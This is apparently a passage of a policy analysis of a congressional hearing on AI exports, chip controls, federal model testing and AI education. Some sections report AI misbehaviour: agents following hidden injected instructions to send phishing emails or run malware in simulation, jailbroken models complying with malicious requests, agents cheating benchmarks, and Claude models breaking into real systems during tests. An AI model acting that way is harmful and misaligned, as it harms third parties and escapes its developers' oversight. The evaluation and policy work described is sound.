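Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, asked what would happen if the world adopted China's AI standards. Kratsios drew a comparison with 5G mobile networks. In Trump's first term, he had traveled the world to warn other countries' technology ministers about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but by then "the damage had already been done". He said the United States had a clear lead in chips, models and applications, and should become the "first mover" while that lead lasted.

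The comparison with telecommunications equipment works best for chips and data centers. A telecommunications company must pay a lot to switch equipment suppliers. Switching AI chip suppliers is also hard, because engineers write software for the chips and train staff to use them. Models are much easier to replace. A company can often switch from an American model to a Chinese one in an afternoon, so being the first to sell a country a model may not give the United States a lasting advantage.

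Kratsios said there had been "better western alternatives" to Huawei, but many buyers chose Huawei anyway, partly because it was cheap. The federal financing is therefore at least as important as the speed of the launch.

### The Biden diffusion rule

Kratsios contrasted the exports program with President Biden's "disastrous diffusion rule", which he said withheld American technology from "partners and allies" and left the market open to China. The rule, published in January 2025, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for a group of close allies and limits on sales to most other countries. His criticism was unfair regarding the closest allies, but reasonable for the many friendly countries outside that group.

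Franklin and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, had written to the administration about the same danger. At the hearing, Franklin asked how Congress should make export controls narrower and easier to enforce. Kratsios deferred to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said the administration already had the tools it needed.

The administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the diffusion rule, which it never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

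That same document introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that the chips would end up elsewhere. American companies' own operations there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The new policy is much narrower than Biden's but shares one of its main rationales, that chips sold to a friendly country can end up serving China.

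### Open-weight models

Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, said China had more than a dozen open-weight models on the market, while American companies had mostly kept theirs closed. Many countries and companies prefer open models because they can adapt them and keep sensitive data on their own machines. She asked how the United States could compete.

Kratsios replied that America's rivals promoted open models "because they are behind". He argued that a company with an inferior model gives it away to attract users. But he agreed that open models had great benefits and said many of the exports program's target countries would probably want them. He mentioned research funding from the National Science Foundation, a startup called Reflection, and an American open model that was among the most downloaded in the world. The model appears in the transcript as "Chat OSS", so he probably meant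 OpenAI's gpt-oss.

He was partly right about the motive. The strongest models are still closed, and a market leader has good reason to charge for access. But companies also release open models to help sell other products. Nvidia benefits if more people need chips to run the models, and a cloud company benefits if customers rent its servers. OpenAI was not behind its competitors when it released gpt-oss.

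Whether a model is behind also matters less to a buyer than Kratsios implied. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers cannot use most closed models, so it has to choose among open ones, and Biggs's count suggests that many of those are Chinese. In August 2026 the Wilson Center still saw the contrast Biggs had described, citing "divergent business strategies" on open models between leading American and Chinese labs.

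American companies disagree about open models. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called them inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and other companies have formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to support them. This makes it harder for the government to promote an American open model abroad, because some of the companies best able to build one do not want to release it.

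### The January rule on Nvidia's H200

Nvidia's H200 is a data center chip from the generation before Blackwell, the company's best generation at the time of the hearing. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the government received 25%, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January, the day after Kratsios testified. BIS had generally refused licenses for these chips, but it now reviews each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The policy also covers AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips.

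McCormick said the administration had "taken off the restrictions" on selling to China. Kratsios corrected him by describing three limits, and his summary was close to the text.

| Limit | Kratsios's description | Text of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No more than 50% of US customer volume | The same, applied separately to each product and to China and Macau combined |
| American supply | No exports unless American companies have enough chips | The exporter certifies that sales will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers |
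| Location | Only for facilities in China | BIS presumes it will deny sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere |

Under the quantity limit, for example, if Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China. If AMD has shipped 400,000 MI325Xs for use in the United States, it can send up to 200,000. China could then receive up to 700,000 chips in total.

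The limit is based on total shipments and appears to include those from before the rule. The allowance for an older chip would therefore remain even after Americans had largely stopped buying it. The formula also does not account for how much the chips would help China. Half a million H200s might be modest next to everything American companies own, including their Blackwells, but a large addition for Chinese companies that cannot legally buy anything better.

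Kratsios made the protection for American customers sound firmer than it is. He said that "unless there is sufficient supply", the chips "won't be exported". But BIS relies on a certificate and supporting data from the seller, who has an interest in the sale. BIS says it will routinely check such claims. Delayed orders should be fairly easy to spot, but it is harder to know what a chip factory would have made instead of H200s for China.

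Kratsios left out several other conditions on chip sales to China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other places. Sales to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out.

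Kratsios also did not mention the government's 25% share. On the day of the hearing, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. The duty appears to be how the government collects its share, because chips made abroad must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China.

McCormick asked Kratsios about the GAIN Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and certain other countries. McCormick opposed it, arguing that it would let foreign competitors replace American suppliers. Kratsios said he had no specific comment on it and that BIS already had the authority it needed. The January rule pursues a similar goal by requiring the supply certificate, but BIS can change that rule whenever the administration wants, while only Congress could repeal the GAIN Act.

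### McCormick's and Foster's arguments

McCormick supported the sales because he wanted American chips to remain the world's standard. He compared them to VHS, the videotape format that beat Betamax. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's products, they have less reason to switch to Huawei's. He also was not worried about copying, because a company that copies last year's chip stays behind the company that designed it.

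This could work if China wanted to depend on Nvidia. But Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200. If the Chinese government intends to replace American chips regardless, the sales may help China's AI companies in the meantime without preventing the switch. McCormick's point about copying also leaves out the main military concern, that China could simply use the chips.

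Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, said the H200 "is not trivial". He asked whether it could help design nuclear weapons, bioweapons or nerve agents, or assist with military logistics, and said the government's own experts would answer yes. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work. Foster answered that China had stolen some of them and that "more is better".

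Kratsios had a reasonable point that refusing to sell H200s would not make any single weapons simulation impossible. Countries designed nuclear weapons long before modern AI chips existed, and a determined military can prioritize its most important work on the computers it already has.

But Foster was right that quantity matters. With more chips, a military can run more simulations, test more designs and train larger models without taking computing power from the civilian economy. The administration's own policy depends on this idea, because there is a security reason to limit H200 sales to 50% of the American total only if additional chips help a country that already has some.

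In November 2026, BIS made a case similar to Foster's when it explained new limits on remote access. It warned that large amounts of computing power could support models used for "more effective weapons of mass destruction", cyberattacks and disinformation. BIS did not withdraw the H200 policy.

Foster also asked how the government would stop hostile users from renting computers anonymously, including North Koreans paying with stolen cryptocurrency. Kratsios said officials had "visibility into the end users who apply for the export license". Officials can therefore see who is buying the chips, and under the January rule they also ask about remote users in certain countries, but this information doesn't show what the users are doing. Foster pointed out that a customer could claim to be developing drugs while working on nerve agents, and Kratsios did not explain how anyone would find out.

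### Approved sales and missing shipments

On the same day as Kratsios's testimony, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a separate hearing on competition with China, McKenzie reported. In November, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. These records are the best available evidence on what happened to the chip sales.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. The largest buyers named were ByteDance and Tencent, each approved for 150,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD combined, including purchases by subsidiaries. Alibaba was approved for 75,000. The committee noted that the Defense Department lists Alibaba and Tencent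 as Chinese military companies.

These approvals are large relative to the 50% limit. The AMD sales described in the article total 300,000 chips. If they were all the same model, AMD would have to ship 600,000 of that model to American customers before it could deliver them all.

The records, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licenses. Few or none of the approved chips may have arrived, though the records do not rule out later deliveries or other routes. If few or none had arrived, the policy had not brought the market share McCormick hoped for or the extra military computing power Foster feared.

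The approvals still show how much the administration was prepared to allow. The Wilson Center wrote in August that the administration had "yet to make major revisions" to Biden's chip controls. That is hard to reconcile with permission to sell nearly 900,000 chips, which BIS would previously have been expected to refuse.

### Location checks and rented computers

Kratsios told McCormick that a Chinese company could not buy H200s for a data center in Malaysia, and that it was "very clear" that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips were unavailable to China. By June there was some doubt about the Blackwell claim. BIS had confirmed on 31 May that a Chinese-owned company needs a license for Blackwells wherever it is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The article suggested that Chinese companies might have been able to buy them abroad without a license for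 up to 18 months, but Trump administration officials disputed whether this gap had ever existed.

Biggs asked Kratsios for examples of location verification technology, which the Action Plan told Commerce to explore, and for advice on how Congress could help. Kratsios gave neither, saying only that the best Nvidia chips remained under export control.

One method of locating a chip uses a server in a known place, which sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow down the area. This would improve on paperwork because it could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Beijing.

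It would not catch a company in Beijing that rents the chip while it stays in Malaysia. The January rule did not fully deal with this either. It made owning H200s abroad very difficult for Chinese companies, but they could still rent computing power from someone else's data center.

BIS addressed rented computing in its November 2026 rule. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it considers these systems less dangerous.

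*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called this the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general was investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China and whether the company had misled investors. The investigation does not establish that either happened, but it suggests that the licensed H200 sales were only part of the problem.

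The November rule took effect on publication, which BIS scheduled for 19 November. Data centers already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license to continue, so the rule's full effect will not be clear before mid-February 2027.

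## NIST, CAISI and the testing of AI models

Members of both parties asked Kratsios about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small NIST office that tests AI models for the government. By late August 2026 the center had published evaluations of three Chinese models that year and had agreed to test models from more American developers. But it had also lost two directors, and by November its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

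### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute to study the dangers of advanced models, including risks to public safety, individual rights and national security. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models and follow federal guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. Its mission changed, but it kept its voluntary agreements and much of its testing work.

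NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for the renamed center. Four involve evaluating AI systems. The center tests models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models. Another duty is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is closer to trade policy than to safety research.

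CAISI is not a regulator. It can't demand access to a model or block a release, and developers can leave the arrangement. The center therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests, as the Safety Institute did.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous abilities is not on the list, although secure deployment might include some of it. But the center was expanding that work, and by early June it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With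 Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### What an evaluation involves

The simplest evaluation is an automated benchmark. Testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, software scores the answers, and the testers compare the score with those of other models tested under the same conditions. CAISI wrote a draft guide to such tests for language models and AI agents, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

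The scores are imprecise. If a model answers 80 of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 8 points, so another model that scores 84 may be no better. In another 2026 report, NIST argued that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results.

Agents are harder to test because they take actions as well as answer questions. Testers usually give an agent tools in a simulated environment, then check what it did. An agent can also cheat, for example by finding a published solution online, and CAISI has written about this problem on its research blog.

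CAISI used both methods in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, which it could do because their weights are public.

One security test measured "agent hijacking". The testers gave an agent an ordinary job and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running the American frontier models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. In another test, the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious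 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These findings are useful to a company that plans to let an agent read its email. They are less informative about what a determined criminal could do, because anyone can download an open-weight model from any country and retrain it to refuse less.

Obernolte praised the report at the hearing. The Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the administration had an interest in the outcome because it was trying to sell American AI abroad. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the center would be more convincing as a neutral tester if it published equally detailed results for American models, as the Safety Institute did in late 2024 when it and its British counterpart released joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

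### Obernolte's question about a statute

Obernolte asked Kratsios whether Congress should put CAISI into law. He argued that its evaluations give regulators in each sector a shared "toolbox", so the drug and aviation regulators don't each have to invent their own tests. He also thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for essentially the same long-term job.

Kratsios did not answer yes or no. He called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda", according to Lima-Strong's transcript, and praised the decision to turn a safety institute into a center for standards and innovation. He then said CAISI should concentrate on what NIST does well, which is standards.

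A standard specifies how to measure something, while an evaluation applies a measurement to a particular model. CAISI needs both, but most of its listed duties are evaluations, and Obernolte had asked about those. Kratsios's answer did not make clear whether he wanted the center to keep doing them. He was clearer when Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, asked how the government should support work on AI risks. Kratsios said NIST and CAISI had a very important role in the science of model evaluation because people need to trust a model, such as a medical one, before they use it.

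He also told Webster that the administration had directed NIST to prioritize international AI standards, partly because American products are easier to export when other countries' standards suit them.

### Frontier models, labels and agents

McBride asked Kratsios about the READ AI Models Act, a bill she had introduced with Obernolte. The bill would have NIST develop a standard set of documents that describe a model's safety, performance and risks. She compared them to nutrition labels. Developers would not have to use them and could choose the parts that applied to their product.

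Kratsios said such ideas were worth looking at, but he did not endorse the bill. He then complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He said most companies will use smaller models fine-tuned, or trained further, on specialized data. He wanted NIST to work out how to measure models in general, so that a bank or a farm business could evaluate its own.

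He was right about ordinary use. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patient records needs to know how often the model misses a drug allergy, and a frontier model's score on a mathematics benchmark won't help much. No government center could test every such model. This is a good argument for McBride's bill, since a common format would be most useful for the thousands of models that no outside expert will examine. The labels' main weakness is that they are voluntary, so a developer with poor results could choose not to publish one.

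His argument works less well for the most serious risks. Any ability to help someone make a biological weapon will probably appear first in the strongest models, and testing a few of those could protect many people. Many fine-tuned models also start from a frontier model and can inherit its flaws. The administration's later actions fit this view better than his. CAISI signed its new testing agreements with frontier developers, and Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary evaluations covered frontier models.

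Foster wanted NIST to work on AI agents. He expected people to do much of their banking and shopping through agents that negotiate with other agents. He said at least six competing standards already covered how agents communicate. The unsettled questions include which data an agent may keep and how it can make a binding contract. Foster wanted NIST to bring the companies together, not write the standards itself. Otherwise, he warned, the result would be a repeat of the early internet, which engineers built quickly without much thought for privacy.

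He also linked agents to digital identity, because when one agent contacts another, the other side needs to know which person authorized it and can be held responsible. Foster said that under Obama, NIST had developed standards for proving identity online, which other countries had adopted but the United States had not.

Kratsios was receptive and said his team had recently discussed agent standards. NIST has since announced an initiative to help the next generation of AI act securely for its users and work smoothly with other systems. This is close to what Foster asked for, but it is only a start. The initiative will be useful if competing companies adopt the same standards.

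### The order to revise NIST's risk framework

In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that Congress had required. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that follows the framework assigns responsibility for its AI systems, identifies what could go wrong in each use, tests for those problems, and decides what to do about the results.

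The Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. These topics take up little of the framework, which recommends, for example, that people with diverse backgrounds take part in decisions about AI risk, and that organizations assess the environmental impact of training their models. Misinformation is more prominent in a 2024 companion document on generative AI.

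Babin described the recommendation differently, saying the plan would revise the framework "to remove bias and discrimination", and asked how this would keep government guidance neutral. Kratsios replied that NIST should focus on measurement science, and that "political rhetoric" devalues and corrupts its work. He hoped to depoliticize the agency as much as possible.

NIST's scientists can measure whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, just as they can measure how often a chatbot invents a news event. An employer may face a lawsuit over the hiring tool whatever words the framework uses. There is a fair case for keeping a technical guide short and free of contested political language, and companies would lose little if NIST deleted only those terms. But the framework would be less useful if NIST also dropped the tests.

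The instruction is itself political, since the White House chose which subjects a scientific agency should stop mentioning. The Wilson Center's August 2026 audit of the plan does not mention a revised framework.

### Whitesides, Beyer and "hypothetical harms"

Whitesides had asked Kratsios about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build an even better one. Some researchers worry that this could produce superintelligent systems faster than anyone could learn to control them. Whitesides said he used AI more and more and was generally enthusiastic about it, but thought it "probably irresponsible not to have a plan".

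Kratsios, who preferred research funding to regulation, said that such "hypothetical harms" had "not been proven in any demonstrable way". Whitesides replied, "We'll see," and added that the matter was important when the future of the human race was at stake.

Beyer returned to the subject in the last questions of the day, saying that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow". He pointed out that even the best computer scientists do not know exactly how neural networks work. Developers train them rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can be sure what the next one will do. He argued that policymakers should be anxious if some of the leading experts are worried. He did not phrase this as a question to Kratsios, who did not respond to it.

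Whitesides had asked for a plan, but Kratsios offered research money and no plan. His worry about regulation was reasonable, because legislators who write rules for a danger they don't understand may ban something harmless and miss the real problem, and the rules can be hard to repeal. But a plan need not restrict companies. The government could decide in advance which test results would cause alarm, who would inform the president, and what powers he would have.

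They disagreed mainly about whether there would be time to react. Governments usually regulate after an accident, which works fairly well for cars because everyone else can learn from a crash. Waiting for proof of harm would work badly for a system that improved itself within weeks and resisted correction, because the first proof could be a catastrophe.

Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened Beyer's side. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Subramanyam sought to add AI containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

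By the autumn there was clear evidence that AI systems can escape the limits their developers intended, which is one of people's worries about superintelligence. That evidence does not show that an AI system has improved itself beyond human control.

The administration responded with voluntary measures. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but by early November the White House had not said how it would check whether they complied, ABC News reported. Trump also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisory council. Beyer went further and became a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, which could limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

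The Action Plan had already directed NIST and CAISI to work with industry on responses to AI incidents, so that AI failures would do less damage to critical services. Progress was slow at first. In May 2026, ten months after the plan, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space", in the words of its subtitle. CAISI later issued practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models, the stage at which the Claude break-ins happened.

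NIST researchers are also working on a way to measure some hypothetical harms. An "uplift" study compares people who use an AI system with people who do not. If 40% of the AI users complete a safe laboratory substitute for a dangerous task, and 25% of the others do, the system has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to such studies until 22 February 2027. These studies can provide the kind of evidence Kratsios asked for without waiting for an attack, though they reveal little about systems that do not exist yet.

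### NIST's budget and the steady-funding claim

The Action Plan gave NIST more work, but the president's fiscal year 2026 budget proposed cutting its funding. Stevens said the budget "slashed" the agency by $325 million and would eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory programs. McKenzie put the proposed cut at 28%, which is consistent with Stevens's figure because NIST's budget was roughly $1.16 billion. Stevens's wording made the proposal sound like a cut that had already happened.

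Stevens spent most of her time on two manufacturing programs. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership advises small and midsize manufacturers through centers in every state, and Manufacturing USA is a network of research institutes where companies and universities share equipment. She said the partnership's Michigan center created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024, and that each dollar spent on the program nationally produces $18 of economic output.

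Those figures probably overstate the program's effect, because some of the companies would have grown without its advice. Her underlying argument was stronger. A goal of the plan is to spread AI through the economy, small factories are slow to adopt new technology, and these centers already visit such factories. Stevens asked Kratsios to commit to making both programs central to the next national manufacturing strategy, which OSTP and NIST were updating. He said he would talk to Lutnick.

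Foushee asked about the Commerce Department's decision in December 2025 to end its award to SMART USA, an institute in Durham, North Carolina, that used AI and digital twins to improve chip manufacturing. She said the government was withdrawing a $285 million investment from a project with more than 120 partners, including Nvidia. The department said the institute did not match the administration's priorities. Foushee suspected that the real aim was to punish a politically divided state.

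She gave no direct evidence of that motive, and Kratsios said he knew no details and praised Trump's record on bringing chip factories to the United States. But the official reason is hard to accept as it stands, because the Action Plan calls for more use of AI in chip manufacturing, which was the institute's purpose. The Wilson Center found that NIST had since revised its call for chip research proposals to include AI-enabled manufacturing and digital twins. So the department still wanted this kind of work, though apparently not from this institute.

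Kratsios's claim that the president's proposals had kept AI research funding steady was true of the National Science Foundation. The 2026 request would have cut the foundation's budget by more than half, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but kept funding for its AI and quantum research at existing levels.

The claim still makes the proposal sound somewhat better for AI than it would have been. AI researchers depend on mathematics, graduate fellowships and shared computers, which are often funded from other parts of the foundation's budget. A university that lost half its federal grants would struggle to maintain a strong AI department, even if its AI grants survived. The proposal would also have cut NIST, the agency the plan relied on for standards and testing, by 28%.

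Congress rejected most of these cuts. The spending law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026, nine days after the hearing, gave the foundation $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. McKenzie had reported a week earlier that the package would keep NIST's funding roughly level. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI.

That is very little for the center's list of duties. It is about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, according to ABC News, even though most of the leading developers are American. Frontier companies can pay a single experienced researcher a substantial fraction of that sum, so the center will find it hard to hire people who know as much as the developers whose models they test.

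### The House bill to make CAISI permanent

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for Obernolte's bill to put the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Babin supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

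An authorization only permits Congress to spend money, and a separate spending law has to provide it. So even the $100 million might have changed little by itself.

The committee approved several related bills the same day. They would give NIST the following work, nearly all of it voluntary for companies.

| Subject | What NIST would do |
|---|---|
| Model documentation | Run a pilot program to develop voluntary resources for describing AI models |
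| Vulnerabilities | Set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems |
| Digital content | Support research and standards for determining where content came from |
| Federal data | Write voluntary guidelines to make it easier to train models on |
| Data centers | Improve how people measure their energy and water use |

The documentation pilot closely resembles what McBride had described to Kratsios. The only serious argument was over the data center bill. Rivas had wanted to offer an amendment adding a study of the effects on nearby communities, and she said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she did. Babin answered that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

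Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have displaced state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That made it much more contentious than a bill about a testing center, but the narrower bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September either. Without a statute, the center still depended on the administration for its name, mission and much of its independence.

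### The White House and the center's independence

The center's director left in April 2026, within days of being hired. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

The center continued its evaluations, testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary study of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Wilson Center took these reports as proof of "an operating evaluation function", but found no public record of how agencies use the results.

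Government purchasing is one use for CAISI's evaluations. The center has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI. If GSA kept a model off the platform because it tested poorly, that would be better evidence of CAISI's influence than another report.

ABC News reported that in August members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI, a company under evaluation, also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Developers have their own reasons to want this, since a favorable government test can reassure customers.

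The center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. Trump signed the order on 29 September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The name is misleading because the center mostly tests ordinary commercial models. Obernolte's bill would rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

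Control of the center has shifted toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said on 12 October that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, around the time its director left after only days in the job.

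In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed people and differ on whether anyone has formally moved, but according to both, the White House has taken closer control of the center.

This could help in some ways. A warning about a dangerous model would reach the president's advisers sooner, and an office with a budget of just $10 million could benefit from powerful supporters. Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). With so many officials involved, the center's findings might otherwise be overlooked.

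Political advisers could soften or withhold a result that embarrassed an American company or complicated a chip sale. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because outsiders can't compare an unpublished report with the tests behind it. In car safety, by contrast, federal researchers publish their crash results, so buyers can see which cars did badly.

Kratsios told Babin in January that he wanted politics out of NIST. If the October report is right, he now shares responsibility for one of its most politically sensitive offices. He could answer the critics fairly easily by letting the center publish its evaluations of American models on a fixed schedule. Companies could be allowed to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

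Under its new name, the center has still issued the incident practices and the draft on uplift studies, which explain how to test a model or respond when a test goes wrong. Buyers and members of Congress also need the test results for particular models.

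## AI education, job training and government hiring

Kratsios's written testimony covers education and job training only briefly, but members of both parties asked about them repeatedly. By late 2026, a student competition he cited had drawn more than 20,000 entrants, and a government hiring program had put about 500 engineers to work. The other programs had dollar figures and targets, but very little evidence of how many people had learned anything.

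### The education task force and the First Lady's pledge

Trump created the AI Education Task Force by executive order in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. Giella (2026), in *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students*, wrote that the order made AI literacy a federal policy and called for teachers to learn to use AI in class. Kratsios told Rouzer that he chaired the task force with the First Lady, Melania Trump, and later told Bonamici that the First Lady had co-chaired some of its meetings.

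The Education Department has issued guidance on how schools can get federal grants for AI projects. The guidance may help schools that want to spend existing grant money on AI, but it does not increase the amount available.

Companies contribute through the First Lady's Pledge to America's Youth, mainly by giving free resources to students and teachers. Kratsios wrote of more than 250 companies but told Bonamici, according to Lima-Strong's transcript, that there were "over 200 commitments" from companies and organizations. His written testimony described hundreds of millions of dollars as a commitment, but he told Rouzer that partners "have donated" the money.

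The two counts are compatible, but companies may not yet have donated what they committed. A company that promises 100,000 free subscriptions worth $100 each can call this a $10 million gift, although it costs the company much less and helps nobody until students use the subscriptions. Kratsios did not say how many schools or students had used the resources. Bonamici was "a bit skeptical" about leaving teacher training entirely to industry, with good reason, since the companies benefit if schools adopt their products.

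Whitesides asked what responsibilities developers should have for children's safety. Kratsios said the administration was looking for gaps in the safeguards, but he talked mostly about teaching children to understand AI and named no duty for companies. AI literacy may help a teenager doubt a chatbot's advice, but it is much less protection for a seven-year-old, or against a product designed to keep children talking.

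### The Presidential AI Challenge

The task force's competition has produced the clearest results. According to the government's web page *Presidential AI Challenge*, student teams study, build or use an AI tool to address a community problem, while educators propose new ways to teach or use AI. The Department of Energy's *About the Challenge* describes state, regional and national rounds.

Kratsios told Rivas in January that students in the Presidential AI Challenge would present their projects at the White House in the spring. The awards ceremony took place there on 9 June. The White House (2026) counted more than 20,000 students from every state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and 49 Defense Department schools abroad, and honored six national champion teams. *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reported that the winning projects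 included tools to help with homework, address bullying and assist visually impaired people. *Melania Trump Honors Winners of Presidential AI Challenge at White House* (Particle.news) put the number of valid projects at more than 2,500 and reported that each student team won $10,000 and cloud computing credits.

That is about one valid project for every eight students, so unless the teams were large, many entrants may not have finished. Twenty thousand is a good number for a first competition, but it is only about one in 2,500 of the country's public school students. The entrants were probably also more interested in AI than most of their classmates. A contest is a good way to find and encourage such students, but it can't do much for general AI literacy.

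### Training grants and apprenticeships

Rouzer asked how the government was working with colleges such as Cape Fear Community College in his North Carolina district. Kratsios said the Labor Department had awarded "nearly $100 million" for training in AI skills. He later told Bonamici the amount was "over 100 million", a difference that may be due to rounding.

He did not say how many workers the grants had trained. If a course cost $2,000 per person, $100 million would pay to train 50,000 of the roughly 170 million people in the labor force. The Wilson Center reported in August 2026 that the Labor Department had also published an AI literacy framework, opened an online portal for AI-related apprenticeships and announced about $50 million in "Rapid Reskill" grants. But across the whole plan, the center found much less evidence of trained workers than of new programs.

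Kratsios also cited an April 2025 executive order that he said called for expanding apprenticeships to "over a million a year". Employers pay apprentices' wages, and therefore much of the cost of training them. If each apprenticeship lasted three years, three million people would be in training at once. The order covers skilled trades in general, so an electrician who wires data centers would count toward the goal, as would a technician who works with AI.

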